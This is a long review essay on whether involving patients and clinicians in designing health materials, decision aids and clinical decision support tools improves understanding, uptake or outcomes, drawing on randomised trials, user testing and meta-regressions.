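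Patients generally found the tools clear and easy to use. Clinicians worried more about whether the information was up to date, and whether tools that ignored some risk factors would lead to too much or too little treatment. For example, patients thought an aid on rectal cancer treatment presented its information clearly, while a quarter of the surgeons thought it lacked specific information. However, cancer specialists were happier than patients with a tool for women with inherited breast cancer risk.

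Some patients also doubted the accuracy of tools they thought would be useful. In a study of software that assesses photographs of skin lesions, 60% of patients thought it would speed up diagnosis, but 85% worried about its accuracy without a physical examination.

Clinicians' doubts may affect adoption. In one study, 81% of clinicians used Statin Choice, the Mayo Clinic aid on cholesterol drugs, but only 28% routinely used a similar aid on diabetes drugs. Clinicians considered the diabetes aid less relevant and poorly supported by evidence.

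The review is less useful for understanding opaque tools than its title suggests. Its searches ended in February 2022, before language models came into wide use. Hassan and colleagues required tools to use machine learning, but they included Statin Choice and several risk calculators, which are probably easier to understand than a model like the one in the Austin knee trials. The studies had no control groups, so patients may have liked the personalized information rather than anything the AI added. The reviewers also did not report how developers built the tools, so readers cannot use the findings to compare tools made with and without patient involvement.

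In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) cite the review and caution that the usefulness patients reported is not the same outcome as decision quality.

### Tokenism and the organisers' reply

Involvement is tokenistic when a team includes patients for appearances and gives them little influence. Patients who had helped write health guidelines describe this in *Principles and Strategies for Interest‐Holder Engagement in Health Guideline Development* (2026). One said that academics brought in people with lived experience only after writing the draft. Another compared herself to something taken out of a cupboard to approve a plan: "Okay, back in the cupboard, and we'll see you another time."

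The same criticism can apply to AI projects, because a team may have chosen the data and the outcome before involving any patients. Reynolds and colleagues write that involvement often means reviewing documents after researchers have made the critical decisions.

Some teams say openly that patients had little influence. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (2026), three advisers helped remove technical and promotional language from trial materials, but public contributors had no authority over the design, outcomes or analysis. *The FINESSE (Artificial Intelligence Stress Echo) study* (2026), a protocol for a model that reads heart scans, explains that patients took no part in the initial design because the data already existed. A patient group later reviewed how the project used confidential records, which was a real responsibility but gave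 patients no influence over what the model predicts.

People who run involvement projects largely accept the criticism and argue for doing the work earlier and better. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration* of language models in health chatbots (2025) draws on the development of MARVIN, a chatbot for people with HIV, and recommends fair pay, shared power over decisions and a record of what the team decided. AI-Multiply placed two patient contributors in its weekly data meetings, although researchers were wary at first, and devised a traffic-light system to show which suggestions were feasible. Its contributors asked for explanations when researchers rejected a suggestion.

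Earlier involvement has drawbacks. AI-Multiply's budget allowed each of the two contributors to attend only every other data meeting. One junior researcher felt that the team sometimes brought people in before it knew what it was doing.

Starting early doesn't guarantee influence either. AI-Multiply consulted 42 people while it was still preparing its main funding bid, but its records lacked data on quality of life. Explaining this to patients is better than ignoring them, but someone would have to collect the data before a tool could predict the outcome they asked for. Thompson and colleagues point to questionnaires in which patients report their own outcomes as one way to collect it.

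### Who gets recruited

The people who join these projects tend to be those researchers can most easily find. Desai and colleagues spoke only to advocates, who they acknowledge may know more about health and technology than most patients. Spurway and colleagues sought out GP practices in deprived areas with more patients from ethnic minorities, but 14 of their 18 participants were White British. Of the 28 people who had agreed to a second interview, ten declined or were unavailable. Participants' worries about limited English and low health literacy were mostly on behalf of others. Bryant and colleagues recruited 13 people through earlier projects, contacts and word of mouth. Only four were known to be aged 18 to 24, although the chatbot is for young people.

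Professionals can also outnumber the people a project is meant to serve. In *Supporting Families of Children With Cancer Using a Virtual Assistant* (2026), an advisory board of seven professionals and one community advocate suggested changes to the prototype. *PREFER-IT* (2026), a framework for inclusive health AI, came out of a workshop with 37 experts, three of whom were patient experts.

Some people say little even after they join. In AI-Multiply, contributors held back when others seemed to know more, and a few people dominated some sessions. The organisers moved one session from a Friday to avoid clashing with Muslim prayers, and planned to vary the times because 9am excluded parents on the school run.

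Recruiting through organisations that people already trust can bring in a wider range of patients. For AI-Multiply's second patient group, the east London charity Social Action for Health recruited 22 people from its community projects. The charity works with people affected by health inequalities, including some with limited English. However, both AI-Multiply papers evaluate only the Newcastle group, most of whose members had experience of research involvement. The best evidence of patients changing a model therefore comes from people who were used to talking to researchers.

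### What interviews can and cannot show about safety

Patients know about consequences that do not appear in developers' data. In the study of depression after childbirth, patients feared that a high score would lead to a visit from child protective services. A test of the model's accuracy would not detect this fear, because it compares predicted depression with recorded depression. The fear could also make the predictions less accurate if it led patients to be less open about their mood.

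US law gives patients prompt access to their electronic records, so they may see such a score before anyone has explained it. Some patients wanted to read it alone first to prepare, and others wanted someone to go through it with them in person. One developer admitted that patient perspectives were missing from their research, and doubted that developers were the right people to ask patients for them.

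A few interviews can show that a problem exists, but they give little idea of how common it is. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to one user in 100 and 18 people each use it once, there is about an 83% chance that none of them will receive any. Patients who receive bad advice may not recognise it, especially when the tool is opaque.

Most of the people in these studies weren't using a working tool. Spurway and colleagues describe their findings as speculative because participants were reacting to a static document. Patients in several studies wanted a clinician to check the AI's output, but experiments are needed to find out whether clinicians catch its errors. Showing that patient involvement makes a tool safer would also require comparing it with a version made without patients, and interviews about one tool don't provide that comparison.

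The finished tool may also differ from the one that people tested. In 2023 the National Eating Disorder Association in the United States withdrew a chatbot that had given users harmful advice about dieting and weight loss. According to Bryant and colleagues, its academic developers said their safeguards should have prevented this, and that someone had edited the chatbot before its release.

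## Randomised trials of materials made with and without patients

To test directly whether involving patients improves a material, researchers can make one version with patients and another without, then randomly assign people to one or the other. Wiles, Kay and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services*, searched for randomised trials of involvement in any part of health care and found 23 by February 2020, with 136,265 participants. The trials covered clinics, community services, training for doctors, research and policy. Two were about patient information. None compared versions of a piece of software made with and without patients. Researchers have mostly studied that question by comparing results across separate trials.

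Wiles and colleagues excluded 64 studies because something other than involvement could have explained the results, their most common reason for exclusion. They judged the 23 trials they included to be at moderate or high risk of bias. Their criteria included how researchers randomised people, whether those assessing the results knew who was in which group, and whether any results were missing. The average trial was clearly at low risk on only 1.3 criteria. Much of this reflects thin reporting, especially in the older trials, so some may have been sounder than their ratings suggest. The reviewers found no evidence that involvement did harm, but most of the trials had not collected data on harm.

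### Deaths among newborns

The most important result in the review comes from four trials of care for pregnant women in Bangladesh, Nepal and Vietnam, covering 83,925 births. Women's groups, community leaders and locally recruited facilitators decided what a programme should contain, planned how to run it and helped deliver it. In the comparison areas, women received education and support that professionals had developed without them. There were 1,028 newborn deaths in the areas with community involvement and 1,282 in the others, and the risk of death was about 16% lower with community involvement (risk ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.91).

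Two of the four trials found a clear reduction in newborn deaths, one found a reduction only in its third year, and one found none. Deaths among mothers were almost equal, at 80 and 78. In one of the Bangladeshi trials, 63 mothers died in the areas with women's groups and 35 in the comparison areas. Its researchers found no common cause and did not think the programme was responsible.

These trials show that involving people can save lives, but they are weak evidence about software. The women's groups were part of the service and kept working throughout the trial, so the results don't separate the benefit of a better-designed programme from the benefit of having neighbours run it. When a software team consults patients and then releases a finished product, no such group keeps working after the release.

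Researchers in the newborn trials could also measure deaths because nearly 3 in every 100 newborns died, but they still needed tens of thousands of births. The trials of written materials were too small or too short to detect serious harm.

### Two hospital leaflets

In *Development and Evaluation of Written Patient Information for Endoscopic Procedures* (1997), Aabakken, Baasland and colleagues asked 136 patients at an Oslo hospital where they got their information and what else they wanted to know. The team wrote new brochures for three endoscopic procedures (examinations with a camera on a flexible tube) and randomly gave 235 patients either a new brochure or the old one.

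Average anxiety before the procedure was 1.9 on a five-point scale with the new brochures and 2.1 with the old one. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores correspond to "slightly anxious". Wiles and colleagues count this result in favour of involvement, while Cochrane's *Consumer involvement in the development of healthcare policy and research*, an earlier review that covers the same trial, concludes that consultation did not affect anxiety. A difference of 0.2 points seems too small for many patients to notice. Wiles and colleagues report no difference in satisfaction. The new brochures had also been freshly rewritten, and staff might have achieved the same result without asking any patients.

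The other trial, which Chumbley published in 2002, was about patient-controlled analgesia, in which patients press a button to give themselves pain relief after surgery. It compared a leaflet that patients and professionals had written together with one by professionals alone, in 100 surgical patients in the UK. Its results, as SUPPORT Summaries' *What are the impacts of consumer involvement in developing healthcare policy* (2016) reports them, show large gains in knowledge:

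| Outcome | Leaflet written with patients | Leaflet by professionals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the information very or extremely clear | 84% | 48% |
| Wanted no further information | 30% | 8% |
| Knew that the pump contained morphine | 49% | 7% |
| Recognised that it could cause all the listed side effects | 58% | 0% |

Patients worried about using the pump just as much with either leaflet.

These gains could matter for safety. A patient who has reacted badly to morphine needs to know that the pump contains it. But about half of the patients given the better leaflet still didn't know, and the trial did not show whether knowing changed how anyone used the pump. Wiles and colleagues could not judge most kinds of bias in the two leaflet trials because the articles gave too little detail, and they rated one at high risk of bias from missing and selectively reported results.

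### User testing of written information

Involving patients doesn't always make a document clearer. *Consumer involvement in consent document development* (Guarino, Elbourne and colleagues, 2006) compared a consent document developed by a group of potential participants with one developed by the investigators, within a larger trial of 1,092 Gulf War veterans. On a scale from 0 to 1, average understanding was 0.728 with the investigators' document and only 0.006 higher with the veterans'. Satisfaction and adherence to the trial did not differ either. The review *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* reports a similar result for a consent form simplified by a research nurse, an ethics board member and a healthy volunteer. Readers scored 69% on understanding, against 67% for the standard form.

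In user testing, lay people use a document rather than write or approve it, and researchers watch where they fail. Each person reads one version and then answers about 20 factual questions with the document in front of them, first finding each answer and then explaining it in their own words. If people can't find an answer, the headings or layout probably need work, and if they find it but can't explain it, the wording probably does. Writers and designers revise the document, and a new group tests it. Developers of medicine leaflets use the method widely, and the European threshold for those leaflets is that at least eight in ten readers can find and understand each point.

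Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011), in *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it...*, user-tested the ten-page information sheet for a British leukaemia trial. Twenty people read the original, and only three could find and understand all 21 key facts. Some could not tell whether the trial compared three, four or five treatments. The team shortened sentences, added a contents list and a summary, and replaced "nausea and vomiting" with "feeling and being sick". They tested a first revision on ten people and a second on 20.

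The team then ran a randomised trial with 116 new readers. Of those given the revised sheet, 66% found and understood all 21 facts, compared with 15% of those given the original. The aim of the trial described in the sheet was found and explained by 49 of 61 people with the revised version, compared with 18 of 55 with the original. The two sheets took about as long to read, but answering the questions took an average of 26 minutes with the revised sheet and 42 with the original.

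The difference between 66% and 15% is partly due to the strict measure, which counts one missed fact as a failure. Readers of the original sheet found 91% of the answers, and readers of the revision found 98%. The team had also used the same 21 questions to guide the revision, which gave the new sheet an advantage in the trial. Two of the four authors had a commercial interest, one as a director of a company that sells user testing and the other as a seller of graphic design services to drug companies. Even so, the gap is so large that these factors probably don't explain all of it.

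The readers were people aged 55 and over who imagined having leukaemia. The researchers excluded anyone with close personal experience of it. Such readers can show whether a document is clear to newcomers, but they can't tell the team which facts matter most to someone who is ill. People with relevant experience can also misunderstand an information sheet. In *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial*, some people who had been through fertility treatment gave wrong answers about a hormone and the timing of doses. After the team changed the wording and added a graphic, all 20 readers answered both questions correctly.

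Like usability testing, user testing can't show whether the content is correct. In the leukaemia sheet, "disease going into complete remission" became "getting rid of the leukaemia". Knapp and colleagues took care to keep the original meaning, but leukaemia can return after a complete remission, so the new phrase is more optimistic. A reader who repeated it accurately would have passed the test. Clinicians need to review the content to catch this kind of change.

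### Recruitment in the START trials

Knapp and colleagues wondered whether clearer sheets would also lead more people to join trials. START, a programme funded by the UK's Medical Research Council, was set up to test ways of improving recruitment, and user-tested information sheets were among the first it tested. Rick, Graffy and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic techniques for assisting recruitment to trials (START)*, justified the choice partly with the Cochrane evidence that consulting patients makes information more readable. They placed a small experiment inside each of several real trials. Everyone invited by post received either the trial's ordinary information sheet and letter or a user-tested version.

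Man, Rick and Bower (2015), in *Improving recruitment to a study of telehealth management for long-term conditions*, describe changes to the documents for two trials of telephone and computer support, one for people with depression and one for people at risk of heart disease. Each trial's documents went through three rounds of user testing, with ten people in each round. The sheets went from 15 sections to eight, and the covering letters became about a third shorter. The testers were healthy members of the public, and for the depression trial the team excluded anyone treated for depression in the previous six months.

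The evidence on readability within START is limited. Readability scores, which mostly reflect the length of words and sentences, stayed the same or improved for both of these trials, although the information sheets grew longer. For a trial in older people with low-severity depression, *Can we improve recruitment to trials and informed consent* reports that 30 people tested the new sheet and that readers found and understood significantly more information. The randomised leukaemia study is still the strongest evidence that user testing improves understanding.

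There is much more evidence on recruitment. *Can we achieve better recruitment by providing better information?* (Madurasinghe, Bower and colleagues, 2021) pooled six experiments. An odds ratio above 1 means that more people joined after receiving the user-tested version.

| What the host trial was testing | People invited | Odds ratio for joining (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Care for older people with low-severity depression | 11,531 | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.33) |
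| Foot care to prevent falls | 4,599 | 1.01 (0.71 to 1.45) |
| A web-based programme for type 2 diabetes | 4,880 | 1.04 (0.59 to 1.85) |
| Eye screening intervals in diabetes | 3,169 | 0.95 (0.75 to 1.20) |
| A blood test for lung cancer | 2,262 | 1.02 (0.66 to 1.56) |
| Telephone and computer support for depression | 1,364 | 1.63 (1.00 to 2.67) |
| All six | 27,805 | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.19) |

Overall, 7.2% of people joined after receiving the user-tested version and 6.8% after the ordinary one. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 percentage points fewer people joining with the user-tested version to 1.2 points more. The depression trial, which reported first, found a larger difference (6.3% compared with 4.0%), but the other five found almost none. The two groups were also about equally likely to express interest and, in the three trials that recorded refusals, to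 send back a refusal.

START contacted at least 225 trial teams and eight signed up, so the host trials were a small, self-selected group. Madurasinghe and colleagues note that experienced teams may already have written good sheets, leaving less room for improvement. Their analysis did not measure understanding among the people invited, so it can't show whether the new sheets informed people without persuading them or went unread.

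### Understanding and action

In these studies, involving lay people often improved what readers knew or could find, but had little effect on how they felt or what they did. In one study from Wiles and colleagues' review, Choi developed a smoking programme with an American Indian community group and tested it with 624 smokers. More of those in the community-designed programme said they had quit, but saliva tests showed no difference, so self-reports alone would have suggested that involvement changed behaviour.

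One reason for the gap may be that a lack of understanding isn't what stops people from acting. Man and colleagues cite a review in which about a third of patients refused to take part in telehealth programmes, mostly because they weren't interested or didn't think they needed to monitor their health. A clearer sheet can't do much about either. Many people may also throw away an invitation after glancing at the letter, so the quality of the sheet inside makes no difference.

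Recruitment is also an imperfect measure of whether information helps. People who understand a trial better may have good reasons not to join, so a good information sheet could improve decisions without changing the number who do. A decision aid can likewise lead some patients towards surgery and others away from it. The START result is still discouraging for adoption, because accepting an invitation is similar to taking up a tool that a clinic offers. The comparison is inexact because people read an invitation once, while a clinician may use a tool many times a day, so a confusing layout would waste far more time.

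All of these trials tested documents that patients can read in full. User testing depends on this, because the researcher knows which passage holds the answer and can see whether the reader finds it. The same method would show whether patients can find a 68% chance of improvement in an AI report on their knee and explain what it means. It would not show whether they understand why the figure is 68%, because no passage would contain that answer.

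## Comparisons across trials: does involvement predict benefit or use?

Researchers have run hundreds of trials comparing health tools with usual care. Only some of the tools' developers involved users in the design, so reviewers can check whether the tools designed with users did better. This is much cheaper than building two versions of a tool and testing them against each other, but it gives weaker evidence.

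### How researchers compare trials

Trials measure different things, such as steps walked or fruit eaten, so reviewers put the results on a common scale. One is Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If results in both groups follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average person with the tool did better than about 69% of people without it.

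In a moderator analysis, reviewers sort the trials by some feature, such as whether users helped with the design. They average the effects within each category, giving more weight to more precise trials, and test whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. A meta-regression does the same with an equation, which can include several features at once:

effect in a trial = a + b × feature + differences between trials + chance error

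The feature is coded 1 if the trial's tool has it and 0 if not, so b is the average difference in effect between tools with and without it.

This difference is only an association. Randomisation within each trial makes the people who received the tool similar to those who didn't, but nobody randomly assigned developers to involve users. Teams might, for example, run focus groups mostly when they want to reach teenagers who ignore health advice. Their tools might then have small effects because these teenagers are hard to persuade, and b would be negative even if the focus groups had helped. Reviewers can adjust for this confounding by adding the difficulty of the audience to the equation, but only if trials report it and there are enough trials to separate its effect from that of the focus groups.

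*Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls* found at least one of three serious flaws in 57 of 81 meta-regressions. One was overfitting, or testing so many features on so few trials that the equation picks up chance patterns. Another was the ecological fallacy, or drawing conclusions about individuals from averages for whole trials. The reviewers who ran the analyses acknowledged such limits in only two of the 57.

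### Health games designed with their players

The most direct analysis of user involvement covers digital games that promote healthy behaviour, such as eating better or managing an illness. In *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games*, DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues (2016) analysed 58 games in 61 randomised evaluations. They sorted the games by whether users had no part in the design, only tested a finished version, or took part in participatory design. In participatory design, users either gave ideas and feedback from an early stage, as informants, or joined the team as co-designers.

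The results for behaviour were the opposite of what DeSmet and colleagues expected:

| Users' part in the design | Trials | People | Effect on behaviour, g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3,238 | 0.540 (−0.230 to 1.311) |
| Tested a finished version only | 4 | 430 | 0.520 (0.150 to 0.890) |
| Informants or co-designers | 14 | 8,016 | 0.075 (0.017 to 0.133) |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average player of a participatory game did better than about 53% of the control group, compared with about 70% for games that users had only tested.

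The difference between these two categories was statistically significant, but it depends on four trials that averaged about 108 people each, while the participatory trials averaged more than 570. Small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so a few small published trials can make a method look better than it is. DeSmet and colleagues found this publication bias in the results for knowledge, attitudes and other influences on behaviour. The four games made without users had a higher average result than the participatory games, but their results varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

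Participatory games also did less for self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can carry out the behaviour. The effect was 0.171 in nine trials of participatory games and 0.384 in eight trials of games made without users. This comparison is more reliable because the eight trials gave similar results. But self-efficacy was the only influence on behaviour for which involvement made a significant difference. When DeSmet and colleagues combined all these influences, the effect was 0.265 with participatory design and 0.288 with no involvement.

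The effects varied with what users had worked on. Four games in which users had co-designed the challenge had an effect of 0.791 on the influences on behaviour, compared with 0.192 for the others. Three games in which users had helped to create the levels had an effect of 0.771, compared with 0.191. But games with co-designed characters had no effect on behaviour (−0.022, compared with 0.107), and neither did the one game with a co-designed world (−0.075, compared with 0.095). Involving users in the educational content, or in more parts of the game, made no difference.

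The evidence is too weak to conclude that users should work on how a game plays and leave its appearance to designers, though DeSmet and colleagues lean that way and see more support for informants than for co-designers. They ran at least 41 tests on individual game elements, and five were significant, two of which were the same result for levels. About two of the 41 would be significant by chance. The strongest results also come from only 318 people for the challenge and 231 for the levels. These ideas could be tested on the next game, but they may not apply at all to decision aids, which are meant to help people choose rather than push them towards one behaviour.

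### Whether clinicians use decision support

In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) studied adoption, which they call uptake. They included controlled trials from 2000 to August 2020 in which clinicians were free to ignore the system, provided the trial reported how many times clinicians used it out of the number of times they could have.

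Of 443 trials that otherwise qualified, only 55 (12.4%) reported uptake. A 2011 guideline for trials of electronic health tools recommends reporting uptake, but the share of trials that did so was 11.9% up to 2011 and 13.2% afterwards. Trials in which clinicians ignored the system may be less likely to report uptake, so true uptake could be lower than the published figures.

Pooled uptake was 34.2% (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%), but it depended on what the trials counted. Uptake was 26.1% when trials counted responses to individual prompts, 32.9% when they counted patients for whom clinicians used the system, and 65.6% when they counted clinicians who used it at least once.

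To find out what predicted uptake, Kouri and colleagues coded each system for 52 features. They tested each feature alone, kept those with a p-value below 0.25, and compared every combination of these to arrive at a simpler model. Two features were clearly associated with higher uptake. The first was a formal check, before the trial, that the patient data the system needed were available and of good quality. The second was addressing other barriers to the recommended behaviour, such as the cost of a medicine.

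The model gives its results in log-odds, which need converting. The odds of use are the chance of use divided by the chance of non-use, so uptake of 34.2% gives odds of 0.342 / 0.658, or 0.52. The natural logarithm of 0.52 is −0.65. The coefficient for checking the data is 1.21, and adding it gives 0.56. Converting back:

uptake = e^0.56 / (1 + e^0.56) = 0.64

So uptake would rise from about 34% to about 64%. The confidence interval for the coefficient, 0.24 to 2.19, corresponds to uptake between 40% and 82%.

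This example treats 34.2% as the uptake without a data check, but it is the average for all the systems, and developers had checked the data for 21 of the 58 in the model. If we allow for that and hold the other features at their average, uptake is roughly 25% without the check and 53% with it. Both calculations compare different sets of trials, so a hospital that checked its data would not necessarily see a rise of 30 points. Teams that check their data may also be better at many other things.

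The coefficient for tackling other barriers was larger, at 1.64 (interval 0.22 to 3.07), but only seven systems had this feature. The model explained 38.6% of the variation in uptake between trials, and Kouri and colleagues call it exploratory.

### Usability testing and local users

Two of the 52 features are close to what we mean by user involvement: whether the developers had formally evaluated usability and found the system usable, and whether they had consulted local users while planning or introducing it. Neither is in the final model, so each was either too weakly associated with uptake on its own or dropped when the researchers simplified the model.

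Pilot testing that included a check on accuracy did reach the final model, but it was associated with lower uptake. Its coefficient was −0.96 (−1.98 to 0.05), which would lower uptake from 34% to about 17%. Pilot testing itself probably doesn't put clinicians off. Teams may test more carefully when a system is complicated or when they expect resistance, and both would lower uptake anyway. The result could also be chance (p = 0.06). Confounding or chance could also hide a benefit of consulting users.

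The model could also miss a benefit of involvement that works through another feature. Suppose GPs at a planning workshop point out that patients can't afford the recommended drug, and the team arranges a subsidy. If the subsidy raises uptake, a model that includes both consulting users and addressing barriers will attribute most of the increase to the subsidy and little to the workshop. The same applies to data quality, which Rambach and colleagues found clinicians often comment on when developers involve them. But developers can also check data by reviewing charts, without asking users.

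The coding is also rough, because it records each feature only as a yes or a no. Study authors checked how Kouri and colleagues had coded their systems in 30 of the publications, and corrected an average of 8.7 of the 52 answers. The other 25 trials had no such corrections. Random errors like these usually make associations look weaker than they are.

Most of the systems followed clinical guidelines, so the uptake figures are mainly about tools whose reasoning clinicians could look up.

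### Tools that also advise patients

Clinicians may use a system without it improving care. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analysed 162 randomised trials and counted a system as effective if it significantly improved its main outcomes, either in what clinicians did or in patients' health. By this standard, 58% of the systems were effective.

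Systems that advised patients as well as clinicians had 2.77 times the odds of being effective compared with systems that advised only clinicians (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 7.17). If a system for clinicians alone had a 50% chance of being effective, one that also advised patients would have a chance of about 73% (52% to 88%). Roshanov and colleagues suggest that systems that advise patients may encourage them to take an active part in their care, or give them advice they can act on outside the visit. The patients in these trials received advice, but they did not necessarily help to design the systems.

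Roshanov and colleagues found that the odds of success were 4.35 times higher when a system's developers ran the trial. Developers know how to fit their system into a clinic, but they also have reasons to publish good results and play down bad ones. This complicates studies of user involvement, because teams that design with users usually evaluate their own tools. Roshanov and colleagues could not assess usability or the extent of user training, because trial reports included too little information about them.

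The strongest predictor of success was requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding advice (odds ratio 11.23). Roshanov and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous if clinicians accept the advice just to avoid explaining themselves. They describe a trial of an alert about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Prescribers dropped the order 57% of the time with the alert and 13% without it, which would count as a success in a review based on changed prescriptions. But the investigators stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

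### Head-to-head trials

The fairest test of a feature is a trial comparing systems with and without it. Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, found 66 such trials and grouped them into 14 comparisons. They based these comparisons on what researchers had tested, and none was about involving users in development.

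An older review comes closer. Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, studied 70 trials and coded 15 features, including whether local users had helped to develop the system. Local user involvement was not one of the four features that independently predicted success. The review also covered 11 trials that made direct comparisons, and it reported that effectiveness "remained largely unchanged" when developers recruited local clinicians. Those 11 trials were spread over at least eight features, so this result depends on very few of them, and it concerns clinicians, not patients.

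The reviews often disagree about the same feature:

| Feature | Kawamoto and colleagues | Roshanov and colleagues | Van de Velde and colleagues, direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice appears automatically | Strong predictor of success | No association | Adherence 22.2 points higher than with advice on request |
| Advice appears in the electronic record or ordering system | Success more likely | Success less likely (odds ratio 0.37) | Not compared |
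| Clinician must respond or give a reason | Success more likely | Success much more likely (odds ratio 11.23) | Adherence 0.1 points higher |
| Advice goes to patients | Supported by direct comparisons | Success more likely (odds ratio 2.77) | Adherence 5.1 points higher than with advice to clinicians |
| Local users help with development | Not an independent predictor | Not among the predictors | Not compared |

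Adherence here means how often clinicians or patients followed recommended practice. The biggest contrast is in the third row, where the strongest predictor among 162 trials made almost no difference in direct comparisons. That figure came from only one trial, and three others gave a median of 2 points lower, so the direct evidence is also thin. Still, Van de Velde and colleagues suggest confounding may be the cause, because systems tend to have several features at once and a meta-regression may attribute an effect to the wrong one.

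The result for advice to patients is also uncertain. The 5.1 points is the median of three trials, with an interquartile range of −5.3 to 13.4. In one trial, sending the information to patients instead of clinicians led to 14.7% more emergency department visits. This increase would count against the tool if patients went because the information alarmed them, but not if they went because they needed care.

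Overfitting may explain some of the disagreement between the two meta-regressions. Kawamoto and colleagues tested 15 features on 71 comparisons, of which 23 were unsuccessful. Roshanov and colleagues calculated that testing that many features reliably would take 460 trials, so they limited their main analysis to six features.

### Patient decision aids

Patient decision aids should be the best place to study patient involvement, because there are so many trials. The 2024 Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, includes 209 studies with 107,698 participants and covers 71 decisions. Its subgroup analysis compared the 105 studies in the previous version with the 104 added since, but did not compare aids by how they were developed.

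A trial's age isn't a good proxy for involvement either, because teams' user-centred design scores show no trend over the years. A reviewer could match those scores to the trial results in the Cochrane review, but the underreporting that Witteman and colleagues found would be a problem.

### Explaining the null and negative results

Some of the results for games could be due to participatory games tackling harder problems. Several were sexual health programmes for pupils in their early teens, and changing teenagers' sexual behaviour is probably harder than getting volunteers to eat more fruit. An earlier analysis by DeSmet and colleagues also found that a game's effect depended on the theory behind it and on how long after the game researchers measured the outcome. They split the involvement results by age group and publication year but did not adjust them for theory or follow-up time. If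 participatory teams followed their players for longer, their games would look worse for that reason alone.

Poor reporting affects all of these analyses. Mollon, Chong and colleagues (2009), in *Features predicting the success of computerized decision support for prescribing*, planned to test 28 features on 41 trials, including whether local users had helped with development. They had to abandon the analysis because there were too few trials, the results varied too little, and the trials described their systems poorly. More recently, *An umbrella review on how digital health intervention co-design is conducted* covered 21 reviews, fewer than half of which reported how often and how broadly participants took part. DeSmet and colleagues also had no information on whether users' suggestions made it into the finished games, so a game could count as participatory even if its designers had ignored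 every suggestion.

Only four trials tested games made without users, so a comparison with participatory games could easily miss a real difference or show a false one. More trials of decision support exist, but Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, found extreme variation in the trials' results, which meta-regression did not reduce.

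Involvement may also do less than its supporters expect, or get in the way. DeSmet and colleagues suggest that users without design or health expertise may focus on unimportant details, projects may leave too little time for proper co-design, and features children enjoy may distract them from what a game is meant to teach. *Optimizing Participant Engagement in Cyberhealth Co-Design* cites two reviews that found mixed and sometimes negative results, including misunderstandings that led to conflict between users and developers. In the START experiments, user-tested leaflets brought in almost no extra recruits, which suggests that better design often isn't enough to change what people do.

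The most reliable figure in these studies is probably the effect of 0.075 for participatory games. It comes from 14 trials with more than 8,000 people and fairly consistent results, and even the upper end of its interval is a small effect. Involving users did not guarantee a game that changed behaviour, but we can't tell from these data whether the same games would have done worse without users. I think confounding and the small number of trials explain the apparent harm better than involvement itself does, because the evidence of harm comes mainly from comparisons with a few small trials.

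More meta-regressions are unlikely to settle whether involvement predicts benefit or use. *The perils of meta-regression to identify clinical decision support system success factors* (2015) uses a case study to show how the method can mislead, and recommends head-to-head trials instead. It would be difficult to test user involvement this way, because a team would have to build the same tool twice and keep what it learned from users out of one version. Trials of tools designed around their users, such as EMBED, a decision support system for emergency doctors treating opioid addiction, usually make the easier comparison with usual care. They can show whether the finished tool works, but can't separate the effect of the design process from the effect of having a tool at all.

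## Simulations and a large trial of tools designed around clinicians

In a simulation, clinicians treat invented patients, so researchers can compare old and new versions of a tool without risk to anyone. They can also decide beforehand which responses are right and then count errors. Simulations can't show whether clinicians will open a tool during an ordinary shift. The most detailed evidence on that comes from EMBED, a large trial in American emergency departments.

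### Errors with redesigned tools

In *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency*, Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2014) redesigned the warnings that prescribers in the US Veterans Affairs health system see when a drug may harm the patient, for example because of an allergy. They drew on interviews with prescribers and on human factors research, which studies how people use equipment and why they make mistakes. Two human factors engineers guided physicians, pharmacists and a nurse practitioner as they worked on paper prototypes for eight months. The old warnings came in a scrolling box, and most appeared twice. The new ones appeared once, in a table that included details of the patient's earlier reactions.

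Twenty prescribers then worked through three invented cases with each design, at least two weeks apart. Half started with the new design. In one task, a patient with osteoarthritis wanted more ibuprofen. A pharmacist and a physician had listed the right and wrong responses in advance. Errors included both acting on an inappropriate warning and ignoring a valid one, so the experiment could detect over-reliance as well as inattention.

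Prescribers made a median of 4 errors out of a possible 11 with the old warnings and 2 with the new ones. In the scenario used for timing, they spent a median of 85 seconds on the old warnings and 56 on the new ones. Part of the improvement came from removing the scrolling box. Six prescribers had missed 19 of the old warnings, including two appropriate warnings about critical drug interactions, because the warnings were out of sight.

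The redesign also caused new errors. Two prescribers pressed "Cancel" when they meant to go ahead with the order, perhaps because many programs put "Next" in that corner of the screen. Three needed help to get past their first warning, because the button for accepting the order stayed inactive until they typed a reason. The designers had added both features as improvements and found the problems only by testing with outsiders.

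Prescribers were more satisfied overall with the new warnings and made about half as many errors with them. But their ratings of the warnings' usefulness and of their own performance did not differ significantly between the designs. Russ and colleagues conclude that prescribers' opinions are not enough to judge whether an alert system is safe.

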